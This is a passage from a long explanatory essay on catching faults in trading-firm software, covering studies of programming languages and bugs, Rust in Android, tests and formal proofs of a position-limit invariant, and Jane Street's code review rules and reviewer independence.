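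Comparisons between whole languages are much less clear. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, studied 729 popular projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits, or saved changes. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They compared languages with a statistical model that adjusted for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of commits. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average. The model's coefficients imply that C++ had about 26% more bug fixes than average and Haskell about 21% fewer. Ray and colleagues called the effects of language modest and found that factors such as project size outweighed them. They also warned that the differences might arise because certain kinds of people prefer typed functional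 languages.

In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found many errors. The first TypeScript commit dated from 2003, years before TypeScript existed, because some translation files also end in `.ts`. They asked ten professional developers to judge a sample of 400 commits, and 36% of the supposed bug fixes turned out to be something else. One of them concerned "infix" operators, a word that contains "fix". After they corrected for these errors and for the number of languages tested at once, only four of the eleven differences were still significant. C++ had about 17% more bug fixes than average, and Haskell about 11% fewer. Clojure and Ruby also had fewer, although neither checks types before the program runs.

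Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that one of the statistical corrections was too strict and that the critics had largely replicated their work. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) strongly disagreed in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, and doubted that anyone could answer the question by collecting data from GitHub. In two projects they examined, only 5% of the bugs had anything to do with the language. Yet Ray and colleagues also accept that the effects are small and that there may be none. A later reanalysis, *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), found that the effect of language varied considerably with context and that these data allow no simple, general answer.

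Google's figures are far more favourable. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compares new C++ and Rust code in the phone operating system. Both languages have static types, but Rust's compiler also checks how a program uses memory, so it rejects many programs that would read or overwrite the wrong data. Among medium and large changes, Google's programmers withdrew accepted Rust changes about a quarter as often as accepted C++ changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review.

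The low rollback rate is some evidence that the shorter reviews were not the result of carelessness. Vander Stoep also restricts the comparison to Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. The comparison is still observational, because teams decide what to write in Rust, and C++ changes may more often involve old and tangled code. He gives no margins of error and does not break down the rollbacks by cause, so it is unclear how much the compiler contributed. Rust's advantage in review time widened between 2023 and 2024, which he suspects is due to the team's growing experience with the language.

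Rust also lets programmers relax some of the compiler's checks, inside blocks of code marked `unsafe`. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. One of them contained a fault that could write past the end of its allotted memory, which Google caught before public release. Vander Stoep counts it as the only potential memory vulnerability found in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++. That gap is too wide to be explained mainly by newer Rust code having had less time for faults to surface.

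These results conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues asked which bugs a checker would have caught in the same code, while the GitHub studies compared different programs by different people. If static types removed 15% of public bugs, the effect would be about the size of Haskell's corrected advantage and hard to detect in data where a third of the bug labels are wrong. The comparison between Rust and C++ also includes the effect of Rust's memory checks, and C++ is unusually weak on memory safety.

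The Android figures are the closest guide for a trading firm that sends orders from C++ code. A firm that uses Java can expect a much smaller benefit, since Java already prevents most memory faults. Gao and colleagues' estimate is relevant to a firm with strategies in Python. Like JavaScript, Python leaves types unchecked until the program runs, though it stops with an error when someone adds a number to text. The GitHub comparison is of little use to these firms because it covers only open-source projects and mixes many kinds of program.

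All of these studies measured bugs, reviews or withdrawn changes, not wrong orders or lost money. In the JavaScript sample, a misspelled web address counts as much as a broken limit check. If a firm's largest losses come from misunderstood rules, a checker that catches 15% of its bugs may prevent a much smaller share of its losses.

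## Invariants that types cannot express

A limit on holdings is one of the most important rules for a trading firm to get right, but OCaml's types cannot express it. They can keep gross and net quantities separate and record that a risk check took place, but they cannot require the sum of three numbers to stay within a fourth.

Suppose the market maker may now hold up to 10,000 shares. It holds 7,000 and has open, or pending, buy orders for another 2,500. The strategy wants to buy 600 more. If all the orders filled, the firm would hold 7,000 + 2,500 + 600 = 10,100 shares, so the program must refuse. Here are two versions of the check, in which `s` holds the program's current figures:

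```
let may_buy s order = s.position + order <= s.limit
let may_buy s order = s.position + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit
```

The upper line omits the open orders, so it computes 7,600 and accepts the order. Both lines compile because they take the same inputs and return true or false.

The rule that the position plus open buys never exceeds the limit is an invariant, so it must hold for every input, not only the tested ones. It is only part of the specification, the full description of what the program should do. A program that refuses every order satisfies the invariant but is useless to traders, so the specification must also require the program to send every order that fits within the limit.

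### Checking the rule while the program runs

An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs. If the condition is false, OCaml raises an exception and the order never leaves:

```
let send_buy s order =
  assert (s.position + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit);
  send_to_exchange order
```

The reviewer reads the one-line check and makes sure that every order goes through `send_buy`, since an order that another function sends directly would skip the check. He then knows that no order gets past it when the program's own figures add up to more than the limit. This holds for live orders, including those that no test covered.

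An assertion finds the fault only in live trading, and the exception may stop the program with 2,500 shares still open at the exchange. The program could instead refuse the order and keep running. OCaml's compiler also has an option, `-noassert`, that leaves assertions out of the finished program, so the reviewer needs to know whether the firm builds its code with it.

### Expect tests

An expect test stores the program's printed output in the source code. Jane Street took the idea from the tests for Mercurial, a version control system, according to the firm's *Testing with expectations*. The programmer writes code that prints something and leaves the expected output blank. The test runner fills in what the program printed, and she decides whether to accept it. If the output later changes, the test fails and she sees the difference.

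Suppose she runs the faulty check on orders of three sizes:

```
let%expect_test "open orders count towards the limit" =
  let s = { position = 7000; open_buys = 2500; limit = 10000 } in
  List.iter [ 400; 500; 600 ] ~f:(fun order ->
    printf "buy %d: %s\n" order
      (if may_buy s order then "send" else "refuse"));
  [%expect {|
    buy 400: send
    buy 500: send
    buy 600: send |}]
```

The last line is wrong, and she commits it deliberately. Jane Street describes this way of fixing bugs in a post on how it develops software. One feature, the firm's word for a set of changes that it reviews and releases together, adds a test that shows the bug. The next feature contains the fix, so its diff shows the new code and the new behaviour together:

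```
- let may_buy s order = s.position + order <= s.limit
+ let may_buy s order = s.position + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit

      buy 500: send
-     buy 600: send
+     buy 600: refuse
```

A reviewer can see that the program now refuses the order for 600 and still sends the one for 500, which brings the total to exactly 10,000. Someone who can't read OCaml could check the lower half. Committing the bug first also proves that the test can detect it, whereas a test written after the fix might have passed with the old code too.

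Jane Street's programmers test systems with many internal states by running a series of transactions and printing a summary of the state at intervals. The firm expects nearly every change in behaviour to appear in a new test or in the diff of an old one, and nobody can release a feature that breaks a test. Jane Street writes in *The joy of expect tests*, "In expect tests, regressions are just diffs." The firm says these diffs help reviewers but offers no measurements.

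The stored output shows what the program did, which may not be what it should have done. If the programmer had not known about the bug, she could have accepted the three "send" lines as correct, and Jane Street's editors have a key for accepting new output. The reviewer still has to add up 7,000, 2,500 and 600 himself, and doing so gives him a guarantee about only those three orders and that one set of figures.

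### Property tests

A property test checks a general statement against many generated inputs. One such statement is that `may_buy` returns true exactly when the position, open buys and new order add up to no more than the limit.

If the generator picks each of the three numbers evenly between 0 and 10,000, the position and the new order together fit within the limit in about half the cases, and all three numbers together fit in about a sixth. The faulty check is therefore wrong in about a third of cases (1/2 − 1/6), and a hundred random cases would almost certainly expose it. Off-by-one mistakes are much harder to find this way. If the programmer writes `<` instead of `<=`, the answer changes only when the total is exactly 10,000, which happens about once in 20,000 cases. A run of 10,000 cases would miss it about 60% of the time, so it helps to make the generator favour values near the limit.

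This property has a weakness, which is that it repeats the formula it is supposed to check. A tester who forgot about open orders would forget them in both places. It is better to state what the firm cares about:

```
let%test_unit "holding stays within the limit" =
  Quickcheck.test event_lists ~f:(fun events ->
    assert (List.for_all (run start events)
              ~f:(fun s -> s.position <= s.limit)))
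```

Here `event_lists` generates random sequences of events, in which the strategy tries to buy, the exchange fills part of an order, or the exchange confirms a cancellation. The property doesn't refer to open orders, but the faulty check still fails if the strategy tries to buy 5,001 shares twice before either order fills, because the check compares each order with a position of zero and lets both through.

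The reviewer has to read the generator as carefully as the property. If the generator fills each order immediately, no order is ever open, and the faulty check passes every time. A pass means that the computer tried many sequences and found no violation. This is good evidence about similar sequences, but the test may not have tried the one that breaks the rule.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every sequence, by showing that no single event can break the invariant. For the limit check there are four kinds of event:

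- The program sends an order to buy n shares. Open buys rise by n, and the check has just established that the new total fits.
- The exchange fills n shares. The position rises by n and open buys fall by n, so the total stays the same.
- The exchange confirms that it has cancelled n shares. Open buys fall by n.
- The firm sells n shares. The position falls by n.

The invariant holds at the start of the day, when the program has no position and no open orders. Every event preserves it, so it holds after any number of events. With the faulty check, the proof fails, because the check establishes only that the position plus n is within the limit. A proof tool can then produce a counterexample, such as a position of 7,000, open orders of 2,500 and a new order of 600.

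In the notation of Imandra, a commercial proof tool whose language is a subset of OCaml, the statement would look roughly like this:

```
lemma limit_holds s event =
  possible s event && s.position + s.open_buys <= s.limit
  ==>
  (let t = step s event in
   t.position + t.open_buys <= t.limit)
```

The arrow means "implies", and `step` computes the figures after an event. The reviewer can skip the proof because the tool checks it, but he must read the statement and the definition of `possible`, which lists what the proof assumes about the exchange. One assumption is that the exchange never fills more shares than the program counts as open. This assumption fails if the program reduces `open_buys` when it requests a cancellation, because a fill can still arrive before the exchange confirms it.

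Attempting the proof also raises questions that people may not have considered. If a risk manager lowers the limit to 8,000 while the firm holds 9,000 shares, the invariant breaks even though nobody placed an order. When a programmer adds that event to the list, the proof fails, and somebody has to decide what the program should do, such as stop buying or sell 1,000 shares.

### Faults that get past all four

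If somebody types 100,000 as the limit, the program sends the order for 600. The assertion passes, the tests pass because they set their own limit, and the proof remains valid.

Several programs may also send orders at the same time. Suppose the firm holds 7,000 shares, with 2,000 more on order, and two programs each decide to buy 600. Each calculates a total of 9,600, so the assertion passes in both and both send their orders. The total is then 10,200, which is over the limit. A property test or a proof could reveal the problem, but only if it included both programs.

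Stale data can make the correct code give the same answer as the faulty code. Suppose the exchange fills all 2,500 open shares, and the message that closes the orders arrives before the one that updates the position. Until the second message arrives, the program has 7,000 shares recorded as held and none on order. It calculates that buying 600 more would bring the total to 7,600 and buys them, although the firm already holds 9,500.

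Sending all orders through a single program that changes both figures in one step would mostly solve these two problems. But that is a decision about how the firm's programs fit together, and a reviewer would not find it in the diff of a limit check.

### Proofs about trading venues

The best-documented uses of proof in finance concern trading venues, whose rules are often public. UBS, the Swiss bank, paid $14 million in 2015 to settle US charges about its dark pool, a private venue that does not display orders before they trade. In *Case Study*, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015) modeled the venue from its public regulatory filing in about 800 lines of Imandra's language. Their company makes Imandra, and the study was part of its entry in a UBS innovation contest.

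They asked Imandra whether the venue's ranking of orders was transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. It was not. Imandra produced three orders at the same effective price:

| Compared orders | Which ranks higher | Reason in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | They arrived together, and a firm order beats a conditional one, which its sender must still confirm |
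| 2 and 3 | 2 | Both are conditional, and size counts before time |
| 1 and 3 | not 1 | Order 3 arrived earlier |

A computer that sorts orders by this rule can put the same order in different places, depending on which pairs it compares first. Each rule sounds reasonable alone, and Ignatovich and Passmore think the flaw would be very hard to find from trading records. They had not seen UBS's code and warn that the filing is ambiguous, so the fault is in the published rules as they understood them, and the running venue may or may not have shared it. They also wrote down a goal to prove for one of the regulator's complaints, that the venue had accepted prices in fractions of a cent, but do not report a finished proof.

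*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the company, models the London Stock Exchange's price list and proves that an order which must trade at once or lapse always costs exactly £0.01 more than an otherwise identical order that lasts all day. It also reports a timing clash in a model of the exchange's auctions. Under the exchange's rules, an order that expires during an auction stays in until the exchange has matched the auction's orders. The model's code therefore moved the expiry to one tick, or time step, after the scheduled matching, but another feature could delay the matching by one tick, so both happened at once. Each feature worked on its own, and a reviewer reading one diff would miss this kind of interaction. The company had extended the model itself, so the clash is not evidence of a fault at the exchange.

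Little public detail exists about how firms use formal verification. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) lists Goldman Sachs, Itiviti and OneChronos as users but does not describe what they checked. Kerber's survey for practitioners, *Using formal verification to develop higher assurance, more maintainable financial software*, names Bridgewater and Goldman Sachs.

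These proofs are about models, and the program that trades is usually separate code. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) proposes two ways to connect them. The firm can generate tests from the verified model and run them on the production system, and it can audit actual trading for departures from the model. These checks can reveal differences, but they don't extend the proof to the production code.

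### What a proof costs

The usual example of a proof about running code is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 lines of verified C and 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

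NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group then worked, breaks down the total. The design took 2 person-years, and writing and debugging the first C version took a few months. The proof took 12 person-years, and building reusable tools took another 10. NICTA estimated that another similar proof would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building such a kernel in the ordinary way. Jane Street long thought proof too expensive even for its most critical software, but decided in 2026 to build a formal methods team. It attributes all 25 person-years to the proof, which overstates the effort.

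Proofs also take a lot of work to maintain. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code, but the developers needed about a person-year to repair the proof. A trading firm that changes its strategies every day could not keep proofs of them up to date that way. The limit check is a better candidate for proof because it is short and its rule seldom changes. Models also take much less work than proofs about finished code. Ignatovich and Passmore estimate that somebody who knew UBS's rules could write the model of its venue in two weeks.

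### Does the error just move to the specification?

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. One objection is that if the specification is wrong, the error has only moved from the code to the specification, and the proof certifies a faulty program.

seL4 gives partial support to this. NICTA reports that the proof work uncovered about 150 bugs in the specification, almost as many as the 160 in the C code. There were about 150 more in the design. So the specification did start out wrong, but the attempt at proof is also what exposed the mistakes, because a proof fails wherever the specification and the code disagree. Testing had found 16 bugs, though the team spent months on testing and years on proof.

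Passmore and colleagues expect the same in finance. They first have Imandra search for counterexamples within a limited number of steps, because models of real systems and the statements people try to prove about them typically have flaws. They attempt a full proof only when the search finds no more counterexamples. In the UBS study, Ignatovich and Passmore expected that, of two otherwise equal orders, the one with the better price would always trade first. Imandra found a case where it did not, because the venue let clients choose a setting that sometimes held such orders back. The mistake was in the expectation, which needed an exception.

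An unwritten rule is harder to detect. In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) wrote a program for matching orders in auctions and proved it correct with Coq, another proof tool. They also proved that every order trades the same quantity in any two fair results with the same total volume. So if an exchange's result differs from the verified program's, it must break one of the stated rules, unless the records are wrong. They checked one day's auctions in an exchange's 100 largest stocks, and the program flagged three. In each, an order to sell at any price had gone unmatched, and the records contained an update request with exactly the auction's price and time. They suspect that the exchange's system generated these requests, perhaps under some rule unknown to them. When they removed the unmatched sell orders from the data, the violations disappeared. The proof could not show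 whether the exchange or the specification was at fault.

Gaps of this sort are probably common, since regulators' guidelines are mostly incomplete as specifications and nobody has shown that they are consistent, as *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) points out. Errors can also occur outside a correct proof. Lin and colleagues' proofs cover the fee calculation, but not their written claim that a minimum fee of £0.11 on a £1,000 trade amounts to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percent), 24 times the stated rate. The correct figures are 1.1 basis points and about 2.4 times the rate.

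For the limit check, reviewing the specification instead of the code is worthwhile, even though errors can survive in the specification. The invariant is one line, and the traders and risk managers who know whether open orders should count towards the limit can read that line more easily than the code that maintains it. This works less well for rules that can't be stated more simply than the code. If a firm defines a share's fair value as the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, the specification is the formula itself. Proving that the code matches the formula would catch a misplaced bracket, but would not show whether the midpoint is a good estimate.

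## Required reviewers and their independence

Whether reviewers read the code itself or a one-line invariant, the firm has to decide who they are and how many of them must read the same thing. At first Jane Street had one fixed group read every line of its riskiest systems. According to Jane Street's *Designing a code review tool, part 1* (2009), the group read a new system from scratch and each later release as a diff, and tracked its progress in log files that it updated by hand.

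The group could not keep up as the code grew. Programmers also tended to ask for review only when a system was basically finished, so the reviewers got it all at once. The firm began to assign different people to different parts of the code, and by 2014 it had worked out rules for who had to read what.

### Who must approve a change

In 2014, Jane Street published its rules for critical-path code, meaning the systems that help carry an order to the market. Every feature has a seconder, a colleague who acts as a kind of co-designer and should not approve the feature until he believes in it enough to defend it to others. Every file also has three assigned reviewers, who may include the seconder. The others wait until he has finished. All three should read "minutely and carefully" for style, clarity and correctness, and make sure the programmer has adequately tested and documented the change.

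Suppose the programmer who added `pending` to the limit check puts that line in a feature that also changes the file for sending orders. The seconder reads both files. After he approves, the three reviewers of each file read the change to their own file. As many as seven colleagues have then read some of the feature, but only the seconder has to read all of it. The rules don't call for the reviewers of the file that computes `pending`, because the feature doesn't change that file. They are probably the people most likely to remember that the figure subtracts sales from purchases.

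The waiting rule presumably saves the file reviewers from reading a design that the seconder is about to change. According to Jane Street's *Ironing out your development style*, the seconder also presses the author to add tests and split the feature into smaller pieces. This makes more work for the author, but the firm thinks it is generally worthwhile because so many people have to read the result. According to Jane Street's *Patch review vs diff review, revisited*, the firm was already giving each feature a group of full readers, usually the feature's owner and one other person, a year before the 2014 rules.

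The trading desks also build tools that collect and display information for traders. Jane Street reviews these tools more lightly because they send no orders, though a fault in one can still mislead a trader. The seconder checks the style and the "rough sanity" of the change, and few of the files have their own reviewers.

Jane Street arrived at this middle standard after a mistake. Early on, it fully reviewed the code in its critical path and reviewed nothing else. Parts of the unreviewed code turned into "swamps that had to be drained later". This could hurt trading too, for example if a desk came to rely on a spreadsheet-like tool for its prices and nobody had read the formula. The firm concluded that almost all code benefits from some review, but that having three people read it in detail was too much work to require everywhere.

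### How the Iron tool enforces the rules

At first the firm relied on people to remember which standard applied to which code. In 2014 it began using Iron, an in-house tool for reviewing and releasing code, which reads the rules from obligations files stored beside the code. Ian Henry, a programmer at the firm who used Iron but did not design it, explained these files in Jane Street's 2017 talk *How Jane Street Does Code Review*. With invented names and in simplified form, two entries might look like this:

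```
limits.ml : owner anna,  scrutiny critical,  reviewers 3 of (ben, dev, erin, femi)
screen.ml : owner gita,  scrutiny desk_tool, reviewers none
```

The owner is roughly the person to ask about the file. The scrutiny is the review standard. It consists of a name, a description of what reviewers should aim for, the number of reviewers required, and a whole number for the intensity of the review. Iron shows the name to people while they review so that they know how closely to read. The firm can require particular people or, as in the upper line, some number from a group.

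If someone raises a file's scrutiny, the reviewers must read the file again from scratch. Otherwise a quick tool that had once passed a sanity check could become part of a trading system without anyone having read it closely. Suppose Carla raises the scrutiny of a file while Bob has a feature, already approved under the old standard, that changes the same file. If Carla releases first, Iron requires Bob's reviewers to read his change again at the higher level. Jane Street wrote a small formal logic to settle when a feature counts as reviewed in cases like this.

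Jane Street deliberately accepts the boredom of all this rereading for raised scrutiny. In the firm's *Code review that isn't boring*, Minsky makes "don't be boring" a design principle for Iron, because people are bad at thinking carefully about boring things, and rereading a barely changed patch is very boring.

Iron also blocks a release while anyone still has review to do or any review comment is open. Reviewers write these comments in the source code itself. A programmer can mark a comment as something to fix soon, which lets the feature go out and passes the comment to the owner of the file. That is reasonable for a clumsy name but would be a bad idea for a reviewer's doubt about the limit check, so the people involved have to judge which comments can wait.

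The firm extended the same approval to settings. Henry said that it keeps its configuration files and trading limits in Iron, with obligations that let only authorised people release a change to the limits. Someone whose job includes knowing the right figure would then see a mistyped limit in the diff, an error that types, tests and proofs all miss.

Iron can show that a named person accepted a change, but not that they thought about it. (The next section covers how it records what each person has read.) The obligations files are also a weak point, because an edit to one can weaken every later review of the code it covers. A firm that copies this design should review those files at least as strictly as the code.

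digitalfreepen's *Learned at Jane Street* (2017), a former intern's blog post about the summer of 2016, gives a glimpse of how the reviews went in practice. The writer felt that the reviewers had read and understood the code, and that their comments went to the root of the problems. This is the memory of one intern, whose reviewers were also teaching, and the writer warns that it may be unreliable.

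These accounts date from 2014 to 2017, and less is public about the firm's present rules. Jane Street has stopped releasing Iron's code. Crepezzi (2025), in *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street*, says the firm was still using Iron in 2025 and his team wanted to use language models to work out who should review a feature. Minsky (2026), in *Now more than ever*, says code review remains crucial even though AI agents change how it works. The rule of three reviewers is safest to read as the firm's practice in 2014, since it may have changed.

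### What another reviewer adds

Three reviewers sound much safer than one. How much safer they are depends on whether they miss the same things.

Suppose 100 changes each contain one serious fault, and three reviewers each notice 40% of the faults. If they miss faults independently, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they find about 78 of the 100.

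Now suppose that 50 of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer notices 80% of the other 50. One reviewer still finds 40, so his results alone look the same as before. Three reviewers together miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the visible faults, so they find 49.6, and adding more reviewers cannot raise the total above 50.

| Reviewers | Faults found, independent lapses | Faults found, half invisible to all |
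|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 64 | 48 |
| 3 | 78 | 49.6 |
| 5 | 92 | just under 50 |

The third reviewer finds about 14 more faults in one case and fewer than two in the other, for the same salary. Real teams probably fall between the two cases.

A firm could try to estimate how many serious faults its code contains by having two people review the same changes separately and comparing their lists. It would multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the reviewers' lapses are independent, each finds 40 faults and they have 16 in common, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, which is correct. If the reviewers share blind spots, they have 32 faults in common, and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. The firm would conclude that its code contained only 50 serious faults and that three reviewers caught nearly all of them.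 The other 50 would not appear on the reviewers' lists and could be found only in testing or live trading.

Jane Street could not easily make even this comparison from its ordinary reviews, because the file reviewers start after the seconder has finished. The code they read already contains his corrections and any comments he left.

Reviewers can miss the same bug because they review the same material. In the limit check, all three would see the same two lines, and the name `pending` would mislead three reviewers as easily as one. They would also read the same description, written by a programmer who believed her change was right, and the same tests, which might all leave out the case with orders pending on both sides. At a firm that teaches its own style of OCaml, they may also have learned to check for the same mistakes.

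The seconder is the least independent reviewer. Jane Street says that the seconder is often a full collaborator on the change, and someone who helped decide that the check should use `pending` is poorly placed to ask what `pending` means. Reviewers can also edit the code themselves instead of asking for a correction. That saves time, but whoever rewrites a line becomes its author, and somebody else has to review it. Henry says that file reviewers may include the file's original author, who can explain what the code was meant to do. That author may also share the assumption that caused the fault.

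So replacing a good reviewer with a weaker one who sees different things can catch more faults. In the case with the 50 invisible faults, suppose two of the usual reviewers stay and the third is replaced by someone who notices only 30% of faults but is equally likely to notice any of them. The new reviewer finds 15 of the 50 faults the others cannot see. The three together miss a fraction 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028 of the visible faults, so they find 48.6 of those. The total is about 64, compared with 49.6 for three of the usual reviewers.

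The partners who read Jane Street's early code may have been reviewers of this kind, since even those who knew little programming knew what the trading was supposed to do. A trader does much the same when reading the stored output of an expect test and asking why the program still sends the order for 600.

### What studies found about the number of reviewers

The best-known experiment on team size took place in a live commercial project. Adam Porter, Harvey Siy and colleagues reported it in 1997 in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development*. They drew one, two or four reviewers for each team at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also varied whether one team or two inspected the code and, with two teams, whether the author had to repair the faults between inspections. None of these changes significantly affected how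 effectively the teams found defects, though some combinations made inspections take far longer.

If each reviewer independently found 40% of the faults, four would find 87%, and a difference that large would probably have shown up even in noisy data. The result suggests that reviewers miss many of the same faults, that they put in less effort on larger teams, or both. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra reviewers.

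Many software companies use only one or two reviewers per change. Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared review at Microsoft, AMD and several Google-led and open-source projects in 2013, and found that two reviewers were typical. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues examined about nine million reviewed changes at Google for *Modern Code Review* in 2018, and found that the median change had one reviewer and that fewer than a quarter had more than one. One reviewer is therefore workable at a very large scale, but may not be enough for a trading system, because Google can often withdraw a faulty change to a website, while a trading firm can't undo a share purchase.

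How reviewers participate may matter more than how many there are. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. They looked for signs of weak participation, such as developers who approved their own changes, approvals too fast for anyone to have read the code, and reviews with no discussion. After controlling for factors such as each component's size and complexity, they estimated that poor participation was associated with up to five additional defects per component after release, and leaving changes unreviewed with up to two. Neglected components may have had other problems that the statistics did not capture, so the link may not be entirely causal. Still, it is a reason to worry about managers who approve changes without reading them.

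People may also read less carefully when they know that others will read too. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat alone, talked over an intercom, and heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before it ended. The share fell to 62% among students who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. If five listeners each independently have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two listeners at 62%, it is 86%. The extra listeners therefore don't raise the chance of a report, because each listener is less likely to make one.

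The same thing could happen in code review. If each reviewer would find 40% of faults when he knows he is the only one, and 20% when he knows there are two others, three reviewers together find 49%. If the 20% falls to 16%, three reviewers find about as many faults as one.

A 2023 experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues is closer to code review than the intercom emergency is. In it, 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, while the others saw boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Both groups looked over almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high. But of the defects the robot had missed, those who followed it found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. The earlier checker was a machine, so the effect of a trusted colleague could be larger or smaller. The arrangement is still uncomfortably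 similar to Jane Street's, where file reviewers know that a careful seconder has already approved the code. Tracking how long reviewers spend reading would not reveal the problem, since the people who missed more defects had looked just as thoroughly.

Banks and public offices often require two people to approve a decision, a rule they call the four-eyes principle. Jan Schikora tested it in a bribery experiment in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011). Pairs who had to decide together behaved more corruptly than people who decided alone, and their messages showed that arguments about profit tended to prevail over concern for others. The experiment is more relevant to a reviewer's willingness to refuse a release than to their ability to notice mistakes in code. If both approvers sit on the desk that will earn money from a release, the second may give the first reasons to let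 it through.

### One accountable reviewer or several

All this makes a fair case for a single reviewer. He has good reason to read carefully because he knows that nobody will catch what he misses, and after a loss the firm knows whom to ask. Review by one person also takes less time, which could matter when the change corrects a program that is losing money. The EU rules require only that one designated person review a material change.

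Holding a single reviewer accountable does not remove his blind spots. A conscientious reviewer who has always taken `pending` to mean purchases will keep missing the fault, however much he fears the consequences. He may also be tired or new to that part of the code. If he is the only person who understands the file, nobody at the firm will understand it when he leaves. The studies that found little benefit from extra reviewers mostly concern ordinary software, where a missed fault usually does less harm than it would in a program that sends orders.

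Jane Street's rules combine the two approaches. The seconder is accountable as a single reviewer would be, because he must be ready to defend the feature to others. The file reviewers had no part in designing the feature, unless they happened to help, so they are more likely to question it. But when three people share responsibility for a file, each can rely on the other two. Letting any two people from a group of five approve probably makes this worse, since a busy member can leave a difficult feature to somebody else.

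A firm could reduce that risk by making each reviewer solely accountable for one question. For the limit check, one reviewer might trace every quantity in the new line back to its definition, and he would find the subtraction in the definition of `pending`. A trader might work through the case where every purchase fills before any sale, without reading the code. A third reviewer might look for orders that reach the exchange without passing through the check. The firm would give up some overlap, because the other two reviewers would no longer be checking for what one missed. In the case with the invisible faults, though, the overlap caught fewer than ten extra faults in a hundred.

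## Small changes and a record of what was reviewed

A reviewer with one clear question to answer can still lose track of it in a diff of 3,000 lines. Jane Street used to combine many unrelated changes to its order-sending systems into one release, and several people then read every changed file closely. According to the firm's 2013 account, a release cycle in its main repository took from a couple of weeks to three months. The whole release had to wait for its slowest change, so people felt pressure not to delay it over one small point. The firm admits it sometimes released code that wasn't really ready.

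So batching made it harder for reviewers to reject a feature, as well as to stay attentive. The firm then began to review each feature separately and to release whatever was ready every week. Rejecting a feature now delayed only that feature, and its author could try again a week later. Jane Street says this made it easier than ever to say no. But the firm changed its review tool and its working rules at the same time, so we can't tell from its account how much each contributed.

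### Small features and chains of them

In the style Jane Street later described, most features were ten to a few hundred lines long. Programmers split a larger change into a chain of features, each starting from the one before it, and reviewers read only what each feature added. The two features that exposed and then fixed the faulty limit check formed a short chain. If the program had not yet kept a total of open purchases, a third feature between them could have added it. The firm wanted each step to be coherent enough to read and test, and often to release, on its own.

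Releasing the steps separately can be unsafe. If one feature removes an old limit check and the next adds its replacement, a program that goes live between the two has no limit check. Iron can release a whole chain of features in one action.

A chain of seven features needs seven times as many operations as a single feature, so the firm had to make Iron much faster before programmers would put up with chains. Reviewers also had to put reviewing ahead of writing new code, because a chain moves slowly if each feature waits a day for review.

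A few hundred lines is a large change by Google's standards. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) found that the median change at Google was 24 lines and that about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reports typical changes of 32 lines for the Linux kernel, 78 for the Chrome browser and 263 at Lucent, a telecoms company. Under Google's public guidance (copied in Advinans' *Small CLs*), 100 lines is usually reasonable, 1,000 is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone.

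Line counts are a rough guide to review effort. A one-line change to a limit check needs more thought than a 300-line change that renames a variable everywhere.

### What the evidence on size supports

The best-known rule is that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at once. It comes from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sold the review tool Cisco was using. SmartBear summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers of one conferencing product carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the maximum, and that nobody should read faster than about 500 lines an hour.

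Defects found per thousand lines doesn't show how thorough the reviewers were, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose a 100-line change to the trading logic and a 1,000-line renaming each contain five defects, and reviewers find four in each. The reviews are equally thorough, but the first scores 40 defects per thousand lines and the second scores 4. Large changes probably do contain more routine code, so some of the fall in the rate would have appeared even if reviewers had stayed equally attentive.

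The same doubt applies to the finding on review speed. Conley, a programmer who discussed the study on his blog, quotes its finding that reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average defect density in 87% of cases. Tired or careless reviewers would produce that result, but so would sensible reviewers moving quickly through simple code.

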